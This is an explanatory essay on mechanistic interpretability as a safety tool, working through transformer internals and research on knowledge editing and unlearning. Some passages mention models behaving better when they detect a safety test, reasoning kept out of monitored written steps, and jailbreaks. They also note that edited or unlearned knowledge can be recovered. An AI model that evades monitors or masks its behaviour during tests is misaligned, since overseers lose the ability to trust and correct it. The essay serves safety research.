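# Can understanding a transformer's internal computation make AI safer? Removing harmful knowledge, resisting jailbreaks, and detecting uncertainty and sycophancy

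## The argument for looking inside, and the parts of a transformer it relies on

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Almost all current language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. Engineers choose the design and the training procedure, but training sets the billions of numerical weights, and nobody decides what any particular weight is for. Interpretability is the effort to find out what such a network has learned and how it gets from input to output. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, studies the internal steps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of that branch, counts work as mechanistic only if it deals with the network's internal parts and also intervenes on them,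 so that its claims concern causes and not just correlations.

Safety was part of the early motivation for studying transformers' internal computation. In 2021 Nelson Elhage and colleagues compared this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code, as testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. They hoped that success would explain known safety problems and perhaps help researchers anticipate problems in models not yet built.

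Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes the best-known version of the argument in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He traces many of the risks of AI to the fact that nobody can see why a model does what it does. For example, people worry that a model will help someone build a biological weapon because it is very hard to stop a model from learning dangerous information, or from revealing it once learned. Developers can put filters around the model, but there are an enormous number of possible ways past them, which can be discovered only by trial and error. If developers could look inside, Amodei suggests, they might "systematically block all jailbreaks" and also find out what dangerous knowledge a model holds. He makes a similar argument about deception, since asking a model whether it is honest is a poor test of honesty, just as asking people whether they are terrorists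 is a poor way to find terrorists.

Amodei's long-run goal is a "brain scan", a checkup with a high probability of finding tendencies to lie, seek power or give way to jailbreaks. Developers would scan a model, treat it with further training and scan it again. Amodei bet strongly that interpretability would reach that point within five to ten years, and gave Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. Amodei also conceded that the field's scientific progress had not yet shown how to reduce the risks. Even if researchers had identified every concept and mechanism in a model, they would still have to work out how to use that knowledge.

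### Four hopes and what they assume

The argument and the research around it have produced four fairly concrete hopes. Developers might delete dangerous knowledge from a trained model, so that no prompt could bring it out. They might build models that resist jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what it was trained to refuse. They might detect when a model is unsure of its answer, which would help in financial and safety-critical settings where, as Amodei notes, even a few mistakes could do great harm. And they might catch answers meant to please or mislead, from sycophancy, in which a model agrees with or flatters its user at the expense of accuracy, to outright concealment of what the model is doing. Amodei's own examples are jailbreaks, dangerous knowledge and deception, but on dangerous knowledge he writes of characterising what a model knows, which is a much smaller step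 than removing it.

A developer could pursue all of these goals without looking inside the model. Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, including its written reasoning. They are quick and need few resources, and Barez and colleagues regard them as essential for everyday screening. White-box methods read or change a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a particular input) or its weights. The argument for them starts from the limits of testing outputs. Two models can give identical answers to every test question even though one relies on a shortcut that fails elsewhere. A model may also detect a safety test and behave better during it. Tests can show that a model has a capability but cannot fully establish that it lacks one, which matters a good deal when a developer claims to have removed a model's knowledge of how to make a pathogen.

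A newer reason to look inside is that models may be doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. Current models often write out intermediate steps before they answer, and monitors that read only those steps for signs of trouble will miss any reasoning left out. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from Anthropic's interpretability team, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

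None of this shows that looking inside a transformer would succeed where testing fails. That depends on several further assumptions, which are the same for removing harmful knowledge, resisting jailbreaks, detecting uncertainty, and detecting sycophancy.

Looking inside a model only helps if the information researchers need is there. If a disguised harmful request leaves no internal trace of being harmful, nobody can catch it by reading activations, however good the instruments. Researchers also have to locate the information, which is difficult because a network may process the same fact redundantly in many places. Barez and colleagues warn that a component with a strong effect on some behaviour may capture only a small part of the mechanism.

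Researchers then have to read what they found accurately, or change it without doing wide damage. A change that removes ordinary biology along with virology is of little use, as is an alarm that goes off at every mention of a virus. Finding the right place also does not guarantee that a change there will work as intended. One obstacle that Barez and colleagues point to is the "hydra effect", in which other parts of a network compensate for a part that researchers have disabled.

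Finally, the internal representations that researchers find have to stay readable as the model and its prompts change. Developers keep training models after release, and users write prompts that no researcher anticipated. Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen dataset) can rotate the internal representation of a concept, so a tool fitted before fine-tuning may use the wrong direction afterward.

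Some of these hopes depend on more of the assumptions than others. A detector for harmful requests can leave the model unchanged, which avoids damaging its other abilities. Deleting knowledge requires all the assumptions to hold, and also requires that the model have no second copy of the knowledge elsewhere. Barez and colleagues observe that much of the field assumes mechanistic understanding makes systems safer, and that this assumption is largely untested.

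### One forward pass

A forward pass is the computation that turns one input into one prediction. For example, Amodei discusses a request for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which can be phrased so that the next word should be the answer: "The capital of the state containing Dallas is".

The model splits the text into tokens and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each. That vector starts the residual stream at the token's position. The residual stream is a running vector which every layer reads from and adds to, and in a large model it has thousands of entries. Each layer contains an attention module and an MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron), and, leaving aside some rescaling, the bookkeeping is simple:

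stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

The stream at any depth therefore equals the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. This lets researchers ask how much each component contributed to a result.

An attention module consists of several attention heads, which move information from one position to another. Each head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector at every position. It scores how well the query at one position matches the key at another, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the stream at the query's position. In the Dallas prompt, heads can move information from the positions of "Dallas", "state" and "capital" to the final position.

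Heads can also work in sequence, and one such sequence is among the best understood mechanisms in the field. Suppose the model has to continue the text A B C A B. At each position, a head in an early layer records which token came just before, so the position of C carries the information "after B". When the model reaches the second B, a later head, known as an induction head, attends to the position marked "after B" and raises the probability of the token there, C. Barez and colleagues note that in small models made only of attention heads, removing the induction heads harmed the ability to learn from context, as this explanation predicts. Researchers call such a set of cooperating parts a circuit. Few explanations are this tidy, and the survey estimates that a typical circuit accounts for 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

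The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to get a much longer list of numbers, passes each number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. The numbers in the longer list, after the nonlinear function, are the activations of the MLP's neurons. Each neuron adds its own fixed output vector, multiplied by its activation, to the stream. Much factual recall appears to happen in MLP layers. In the Dallas case, according to Amodei, an internal representation of Dallas triggers one of Texas, which together with "capital" triggers Austin.

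After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 5 for Austin, 3 for Dallas and 2 for Houston, the probabilities would be about 84%, 11% and 4%. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

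### Reading and changing an activation

Imagine a model whose residual stream has only three entries, and let its activation at the last position of the Dallas prompt, halfway up the layers, be

h = (2, 1, 3)

Most of the tools that researchers use assume that a concept corresponds to a direction, a line in the space of possible activations, and that the activation's extent along the line measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation. Plenty of concepts behave this way, and for others researchers have found curved surfaces or more tangled arrangements. Here let the direction for "Texas" be v = (0, 0.6, 0.8), which has length one. The projection of h onto v is the sum of the products of their entries:

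0 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.0

One way to find such a direction, which takes little compute, is to take a difference of means. A researcher collects activations on prompts about Texan cities and on similar prompts about cities elsewhere, averages each group, and subtracts the second average from the first. If the averages are (1, 4, 5) and (1, 1, 1), the difference is (0, 3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v. The researcher doesn't need to know how the model computes the state from the city.

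A linear probe is a simple classifier, fitted to labelled examples, that reads one property from an activation. It multiplies each entry by a weight, sums the results, adds a constant called the bias, and converts the total into a probability. The fitted weights usually differ somewhat from a difference of means, but suppose here that they equal v and that the bias is −2. The total is then 3.0 − 2 = 1, and the estimated probability that Texas is represented is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%.

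Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation before the forward pass continues. Adding 2v to h gives (2, 2.2, 4.6), with a projection of 5.0 and a probe reading of 0.95. In a real model, a researcher would then check whether "Austin" became more probable and whether the rest of the text still made sense. Anthropic once amplified a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude, and the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

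Ablation is removal. Researchers ablate a whole head or neuron by setting its output to zero or to its average, and they ablate a direction by subtracting the activation's component along it:

h − 3.0v = (2, 1, 3) − (0, 1.8, 2.4) = (2, −0.8, 0.6)

The new vector's projection onto v is zero, and the probe's reading drops to 0.12. If the model needed that direction to infer Austin from Dallas, the probability of Austin should fall.

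With activation patching, a researcher copies an activation from one run into another. Suppose the same model processes the prompt with San Francisco in place of Dallas, and its activation at the matching point is (4, −1, 2), whose projection onto v is 1.0. Copying in the whole vector replaces everything the Dallas run had computed at that point. A narrower patch copies only the component along v and leaves the rest of h alone, which gives (2, −0.2, 1.4). The probe outputs 0.27 after either patch, but the first patch tests the whole activation and the second tests only the component along v. If the whole patch changes the answer to Sacramento and the narrow one has no effect, then the activation at that point carried information about the state, but not along v.

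Researchers often express the result as the fraction of the difference between the two runs that the patch recovers. Suppose Sacramento has a probability of 0.01 in the Dallas run and 0.81 in the San Francisco run. If the patch raises the Dallas run's probability to 0.61, it has recovered 0.60 of the 0.80 difference, or three quarters.

All these tools need someone to name a concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned directions, or features, drawn from a dictionary with more features than the activation has entries. Its training objective, in the standard version, is to minimise

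squared reconstruction error + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

where λ sets the price of using features. Consider just three features from such a dictionary: v, (1, 0, 0) and (0, −0.8, 0.6). With strengths of 3, 2 and 1 they reproduce h exactly. Setting λ at 2 makes the cheapest solution 2, 1 and 0. The autoencoder has dropped the weakest feature, which is the point of the exercise, but it has also marked Texas down from 3 to 2, although Texas is as present as it ever was. Researchers call this shrinkage, and several later designs exist partly to avoid it.

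People or other language models then label the features by looking at the texts that activate them most. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Even plausible labels still need to be verified. Barez and colleagues caution that many SAE features may be illusory or may have no causal role in the model.

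That caution applies to every tool here that only reads activations. In the earlier example, the next layers of the three-entry model might respond only to the first entry of h. The probe would still read 0.73. Ablating v would lower the reading to 0.12 but leave the first entry at 2, so the model's answer would not change. Texas would be readable from h, but those layers would not be using it. Such unused information is common in large networks, because an activation can carry traces of anything in the text, whether or not the model needs it.

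Negative results can mislead too. A probe may fail to find a concept because the concept does not lie along a line. An ablation may have no effect because the model was not using the direction, or because another part of the network compensated for its removal. Even steering that works perfectly shows only that a direction can influence behaviour, not that the model ordinarily uses it to produce that behaviour or that no other direction could do the same. *J-Space*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, says that anyone who claims to have found an internal representation should also provide evidence that the model uses the same representation across different contexts and operations.

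A probe can warn of danger if it detects a signal that reliably accompanies the danger, even if the model doesn't use that signal. But deleting or suppressing information requires finding the copy the model uses, because removing an unused copy changes little besides the probe's reading.

### Superposition, and whether neurons are clean after all

Early work on image models found some neurons that each seemed to stand for one concept, such as a car or a wheel, which would make them easier to interpret. In language models, however, Anthropic's researchers found that most neurons responded to many unrelated things. They attributed this to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, so that each neuron helps represent many concepts and each concept is spread over many neurons.

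Ablating one concept can also weaken others, an effect called interference, which the three-entry model shows in an exaggerated form. Suppose a second concept, "oil industry", has the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), which shares its third entry with Texas. Its projection in h is 3.6, and ablating Texas reduces that to 1.68, although only Texas was meant to be removed. These two directions overlap by 0.64, but a space of thousands of dimensions has room for a vast number of directions that barely overlap. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.016. Each unintended change is therefore small, but with millions of concepts there are a great many of them.

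If the superposition hypothesis is right, studying neurons one by one won't work. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and much of the field turned to SAEs. In 2026, several groups began to doubt that this shift had been necessary. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with SAE features.

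Nick Cammarata, who had helped build the original case, turned the doubt into a public argument in October with *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), an essay contending that the field misread its founding examples. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah had found a circuit in an image model that seemed to spread a car feature across unrelated dog neurons for later neurons to reassemble. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with that structure. On this account, what looks like arbitrary packing is mostly the result of neurons gradually extending what they detect. For example, one neuron began by detecting "iy", extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy", so the neuron looks incoherent without its history.

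Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. The audits treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". About 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, Cammarata's own project at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Much of the difference reflects better tools and newer models, but some comes from how interpretability is defined. Cammarata says the share depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what one is willing to call a single thing, and presents the whole essay as a working hypothesis.

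The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer measurements, taken on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many MLP blocks. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations on every forward pass, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. A judge model given only the description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts.

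In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic studied what neurons write to the residual stream, whereas most earlier work had studied what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs seem unrelated, but its output is the same each time. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron can add only one concept at a time and still respond to many kinds of input.

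The reception was mixed. Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a top model's inner workings. Scale is also a problem. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the 2.9% allowance from the companion paper to 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model has to keep on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A person cannot read an explanation with 286,000 parts, even if each neuron has a clear label.

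Some of the disagreement may be about different places in the network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects overlapping directions in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not among MLP neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. This view would fit most of the new evidence, which concerns neurons. It fits less well with *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, in which Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still assumed in August that neurons are polysemantic. They also describe an obstacle that would remain even if the components were clean. The components would still have to communicate through the narrow residual stream, which can create strong apparent connections between parts that never interact in practice.

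Linsefors's distinction matters more for the four hopes than the headline percentage does. Probes, steering and the ablation of directions mostly operate on the residual stream, so the Texas-and-oil problem would remain even if every neuron were clean. Clean neurons would help most with finding where a model represents something, since a researcher could start from the model's own parts instead of training an SAE first. They would help less with removing it. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong, even though those neurons generally stand for concepts related to that fact.

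## Deleting stored facts from a trained model

Researchers usually test methods for deleting knowledge from a model on harmless facts, such as which sport an athlete plays. There are many such facts, and their short answers are easy to check. A developer who can't make a model forget that LeBron James plays basketball has little reason to expect to make it forget dangerous knowledge about a pathogen.

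### Causal tracing and the rank-one edit

Much of this work builds on *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Kevin Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to look for where a model stores a fact. They then changed the weights there using ROME (Rank-One Model Editing).

Suppose the prompt is "LeBron James plays the sport of". The researcher runs the model normally and saves its activations, then runs it again with random noise added to the vectors for the name, which obscures whom the prompt is about and makes "basketball" improbable. The researcher repeats the noisy run many times, each time restoring one saved activation at one layer and one token position. If restoring an activation makes "basketball" probable again, that activation carried information needed for the answer. In the GPT models that Meng and colleagues studied, the most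 important activations came from the MLP layers in the middle of the network, at the last token of the subject's name.

ROME then edits one of those layers. It treats the second matrix of the MLP as a memory that maps keys to values. The key k is the list of neuron activations at the last token of the name, and the value is the vector that the layer adds to the stream in response. As *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains, the researcher first searches for a value v* that would make the model give the new answer, and then adds a correction Δ to the matrix W so that

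(W + Δ)k ≈ v*

The correction has rank one, which means that it is a single column vector multiplied by a single row vector. The simplest one that works is

Δ = (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

ROME's own formula also accounts for the other keys that the layer commonly receives, so that the edit changes their values less. A small example shows why this is necessary. Let W have the rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), and let LeBron James have the key (1, 1), which W turns into the value (3, 1). If the desired value is (1, 3), the correction has the rows (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and the edited matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (1, 2), turns LeBron's key into (1, 3). The key (1, −1) keeps its old value because it is at right angles to LeBron's. But the key (1, 0), which might belong to another player, used to give (2, 0) and now gives (1, 1).

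Meng and colleagues tested ROME on thousands of facts in two models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Ordinary fine-tuning changed the target fact in GPT-J every time, but it also made the model answer nearly 90% of prompts about neighbouring subjects incorrectly. ROME's edits carried over to rewordings of the question and did much less damage to answers about neighbouring subjects. They worked best in the middle layers, which causal tracing had identified, and Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood both where and how a model stores facts. Barez and colleagues later wrote that ROME and its successor MEMIT, which edits many facts at once, substantially damaged models' general abilities, and that newer methods such as AlphaEdit have greatly reduced this damage. They also warned that precise editing would help anyone who wants to plant a falsehood in a model. *Tracing and Reversing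 Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that ROME edits leave a trace, since the rank-one shape of the change can reveal which layer someone edited.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing is no guide to which layer to edit. They point out that a successful edit at the traced location doesn't show that the edit had to be there, or that another layer would have been worse. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit to any one of many layers can add a vector large enough to override the old answer, wherever that answer came from.

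Overriding an answer may be good enough for someone who wants to correct an outdated fact. It is a poor way to delete one.

### Looking a fact up and reading it out

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2025) argued that localisation could still help if researchers looked for a different part of the mechanism. Neel Nanda, Mor Geva and others had earlier divided factual recall into stages. In the lookup stage, early MLP layers respond to an athlete's name by adding information about their sport to the residual stream at the name's position. In the extraction stage, later attention heads and MLP layers move that information to the final position and turn it into an output such as "basketball".

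Causal tracing and attribution patching, a faster approximation of activation patching, both score a component by its effect on the final answer. Guo and colleagues expected both methods to score extraction components higher than lookup components, because extraction components act on the answer directly and are shared by many facts, while lookup is spread over several layers. In Gemma-7B, an open model from Google, both methods did score later layers higher. In its successor, Gemma-2-9B, causal tracing also selected some early layers.

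If a developer edits only the extraction components, the early lookup layers still add "basketball" to the stream whenever the name appears. The model no longer says the word when asked in the usual way, but a question in another format may use other extraction components that still read the information, and a little retraining may restore the edited ones. Editing the lookup layers instead should keep the information from entering the stream.

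Guo and colleagues looked for the lookup layers by training linear probes to predict the sport from the activations after each layer. The probes' accuracy in Gemma-7B rose steeply between layers 2 and 7, so the researchers took the MLPs in those layers to be the lookup mechanism. They also found attention heads that seemed to contribute, but left them out because the heads might have other functions too.

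### The basketball experiment

The main test used a dataset of 1,567 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. Guo and colleagues trained Gemma-7B to forget the sport of every basketball player while retaining the other athletes' sports and its general language ability. The training objective was a weighted sum of three terms, one for each aim. The forgetting term was log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct sport, so reducing p has little further effect once p is close to zero.

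They repeated the training, updating a different set of weights each time. The lookup, tracing and random sets contained equal numbers of weights, and two further baselines updated all the MLPs or the whole model. They then tested each model on basketball players held out of training, first with the sentence used in training and then with a multiple-choice question offering football, baseball, basketball and golf. They used MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, to check general ability. All figures are percentages of correct answers, and successful forgetting should lower the first two columns.

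| Weights free to change | Basketball players, training sentence | Basketball players, multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 | 61.3 |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 | 61.1 |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 60.2 |
| Chosen at random | 95.2 | 82.2 | 98.0 | 61.2 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 | 60.6 |
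| All weights | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 | 59.5 |

When tested only with the original sentence, the model edited using attribution patching appeared to have completely forgotten the targeted facts, with no loss of accuracy on other athletes. But it still picked the right sport 76.7% of the time when the question was multiple choice.

After the lookup edit, the model was right 11.0% of the time. Random guessing among the four options would be right about 25% of the time, so the model was avoiding the correct answer. Every athlete whose sport the edit was meant to remove plays basketball, and none of the athletes whose sport it was meant to keep does, so a model could do well by never answering "basketball".

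A second task largely avoids this problem, because avoiding a single word doesn't help a model do it. Guo and colleagues took 16 or 64 athletes from all three sports and trained the models to assign each athlete one of the two wrong sports. On average across Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, only the lookup edits carried over to multiple-choice questions to any meaningful extent. Models with those edits gave the new answer more often than models edited by the other methods, by a margin of more than 40%.

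### Hidden or removed

A model that answers wrongly may have lost the fact or may only have stopped stating it. Relearning tests try to tell which by fine-tuning the model again and checking what it recovers. Many of these tests count the training steps or examples the model needs to regain its accuracy. That count is hard to interpret without knowing how many a model that had never learned the facts would need, and finding that out requires training one from scratch.

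Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a better test and a strict definition of removal to go with it. Consider whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has truly removed the answer, nobody could work out from the remaining weights which of the two years the model had originally learned. With θ for the original weights, U for the unlearning process and Y for the answer, the definition is

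I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I stands for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so the test approximates it. The researchers choose facts that are independent, in the sense that knowing some of them does not help with guessing the others. They make the model unlearn all of the facts, fine-tune it on some and measure its accuracy on the rest. The date of one event doesn't teach a model the date of another. If the untaught dates come back, they must have been in the weights all along.

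Their measure is a ratio:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

Both accuracies are measured on the untaught facts. Deeb and Roger applied the test mainly to Llama 3 8B, using three unlearning methods that fine-tune the model's weights, including RMU, which scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, as long as unlearning had left the model's other abilities mostly intact. Stronger unlearning did not prevent recovery. In a test on historical dates, the model still recovered the forgotten dates even when RMU was strong enough to cut accuracy to 25% on material the model was supposed to keep.

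When Deeb and Roger instead tested invented birthdays that they had taught the model shortly before, two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%. Tests on newly taught facts may therefore overstate how well unlearning removes dangerous knowledge, which a model learns in pretraining.

A low recovery rate doesn't prove removal either. If a method hid each fact in a separate part of the network, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, because training on one part of a skill teaches the rest. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may not require full removal if a developer can make the information hard enough to reach.

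Guo and colleagues used the same test, retraining the model on half of the edited athletes and measuring recovery on the other half. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the lost information after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. The test was informative only on this task. On the basketball task, retraining recovered 100% after every editing method. This is expected, because a model retrained on half of the players can guess that the others play basketball too. On CounterFact, a collection of more varied facts, retraining recovered no more than 7% after any method.

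Guo and colleagues also checked whether the old sport was still readable from the activations. After edits guided by tracing, a probe trained on unedited athletes could identify the edited athletes' original sport almost perfectly in the early layers. The probe did worst after lookup edits, where the activations came to represent the new sport instead. This fits the account of lookup and extraction well, but it partly follows from the method, since they chose the layers for the lookup edits because probes could read the sport there.

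### What knowing the mechanism added

In the basketball experiment, the lookup edit scored 11.0%, against 84.9% for causal tracing. Most of that gap comes from how badly tracing performed. A developer who had never heard of lookup would probably train all the weights, which scored 19.6%, or all the MLPs, which scored 27.9%. The lookup edit scored only 8.6 points lower than training all the weights, and in this range a lower score no longer means less knowledge. Relying on tracing's misleading account of where the facts were stored worked much worse than training all the weights.

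The simple baselines also resisted relearning well. Guo and colleagues found that lookup edits were the most resistant, but they describe training all weights, all MLPs or even randomly chosen MLPs as "competitive". Most of these baselines were also competitive on the probe test in Gemma-2-9B.

The large margin on the individual athletes suggests that some of the gain comes from the mechanism. So does a test in which Guo and colleagues allowed each method only to switch weights off, and compared edits of the same size. Lookup edits still held up best in the multiple-choice format, so they did not succeed just by changing more weights. They also did less damage in some settings. In an earlier version of the study, which changed the sport of 16 athletes to golf in Gemma-7B, the model scored 61.1% on MMLU after a lookup edit and about 57% after training all the weights or all the MLPs.

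These gains required a fairly modest understanding of the model. Guo and colleagues used linear probes to find which layers add the sport to the residual stream, but they didn't need to know how those layers get from a name to a sport. A black-box method couldn't have identified the layers, but identifying them falls far short of recovering the readable source code that Elhage and colleagues had in mind.

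### Erasing a concept from the MLP weights

*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) introduced PISCES, a method that makes more use of the model's internal representations. PISCES targets a whole concept, such as Harry Potter or uranium, and edits the weights directly instead of training the model to forget it.

An MLP's output is a weighted sum of its neurons' output vectors, which are fixed parameters of the model. A sparse autoencoder trained on MLP outputs can therefore also break these vectors into features. To delete a concept, Gur-Arieh and colleagues first look for features that represent it. They multiply each feature's direction by the matrix the model uses to score tokens, keep the features whose highest- or lowest-scoring words relate to the concept, and check the selection by hand. They then pass every neuron's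 output vector through the autoencoder and pick out the vectors in which a chosen feature is strong. In each of these vectors, they set the feature to a negative strength, rebuild the vector from its features, and put it back into the model.

Using the three-feature dictionary from the earlier example, suppose a neuron's output vector is (2, 1, 3), in which the Texas feature has a strength of 3. Setting that strength to −3 and leaving the other two features alone gives (2, −2.6, −1.8). When the neuron is active, it now pushes the residual stream away from Texas as strongly as it used to push toward it. In that sense, PISCES suppresses a concept as well as removing it, although the suppression is in the weights and affects only neurons that used to promote the concept.

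Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested PISCES on eleven concepts in two small chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and tuned every competing method over 100 configurations. Gemma's accuracy on questions about the erased concept fell to 14.3% of its original level, and Llama's fell to 7.7%. Both models kept more than 84% of their accuracy on similar subjects, such as other fantasy series when the erased concept was Harry Potter, and at least 97% of their MMLU score. On Llama, RMU did almost as well as PISCES, leaving 8.3% of the original accuracy.

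PISCES had a clearer advantage in resisting relearning. The researchers fine-tuned the models on text about the erased concept, with the answers removed. Llama regained 65.4% of its original accuracy after erasure with PISCES and 93.2% after erasure with RMU. For Gemma, the figures were 51.5% and 79.4%. MEMIT did about as well as PISCES on Gemma, at 52.1%, but it had cut the model's MMLU score almost in half. PISCES is therefore an improvement on its competitors, but the models had not lost the knowledge, since they regained half to two thirds of their original accuracy.

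Unlike the basketball experiment, this one gives direct evidence that the quality of the interpretation matters. The more closely the selected features matched a concept, the less the model could still answer about it, with a correlation of −0.72 across the eleven concepts. Erasure worked well for golf, baseball and the Republic of Ireland, which had clear features. It did not work well for uranium, which lacked clear features and is the only one of the four that a safety team might want to erase.

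Part of the problem may be how PISCES finds features. It judges them by the words they promote, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge works less well in early layers, where Guo and colleagues located the lookup of athletes' sports. PISCES also doesn't edit attention heads, some of which seem to store knowledge too.

### Old answers that return in a new context

Some edits fail without any retraining. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model they edited to name Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden as president of the United States. The model completed "The President of the United States is" with Trump's name, but went back to Biden's when a question mentioning Biden came before the prompt. They call an edit superficial if it passes the usual tests but reverts in this way.

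Xie and colleagues tested seven editing methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and each made the intended change at least 94% of the time. When a short encyclopedia summary of the old answer was placed before the prompt, the model returned to that answer in 55% of cases edited with ROME and 73% of those edited with AlphaEdit. Barez and colleagues credit AlphaEdit, among other methods, with reducing side effects, so an edit with fewer side effects can still be easy to reverse. The reversion rates probably overstate the problem for ordinary edits, because Xie and colleagues built their test set from cases that had already met their definition of a superficial edit.

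At the subject's name in the early layers, the old answer never ranked above the new one. Certain attention heads added it back at the final position in later layers. Switching off those heads in a model edited with ROME lowered the old answer's average probability from 57% to 36%, but raised the new answer's only from 16% to 21%. Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern in models that had supposedly unlearned a fact. They conclude that the heads hold some of the original knowledge in their own weights, which an edit to an MLP would not reach.

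Copying could explain at least part of this more simply. All of their added contexts contain the old answer, and attention heads are good at copying words from earlier in a prompt, which is most of what the induction heads described earlier do. A head can copy "Joe Biden" from the preceding question whether or not the model still stores who was president. Deeb and Roger's test is stronger evidence of hidden knowledge because it never shows the model the answers being tested.

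### Why relearning works

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (May 2026), Xiao, Xu and colleagues offered an explanation of why forgotten facts come back so easily. They collected MLP activations from Llama-3.1-8B on the material to be forgotten and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. A few components accounted for most of the variation, and many minor ones accounted for the rest.

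Unlearning mainly moved the activations along the dominant components. Relearning then reversed those changes, often by more than 90%, while it reversed changes along the minor components much less. Xiao and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the share of a change that relearning undoes:

share undone ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ² T)

Here σ² is the variance along the component, T is the amount of retraining and c is a constant. If c σ² T equals 3 for a dominant component, relearning undoes about 95% of the change. For a minor component with a hundredth of the variance, the value is 0.03, and the same retraining undoes about 3%. If this account is right, existing methods make nearly all of their changes along the dominant components, where retraining reverses them most easily. The derivation assumes that training is approximately linear and that the retraining data vary along the same dominant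 directions as the forgotten material.

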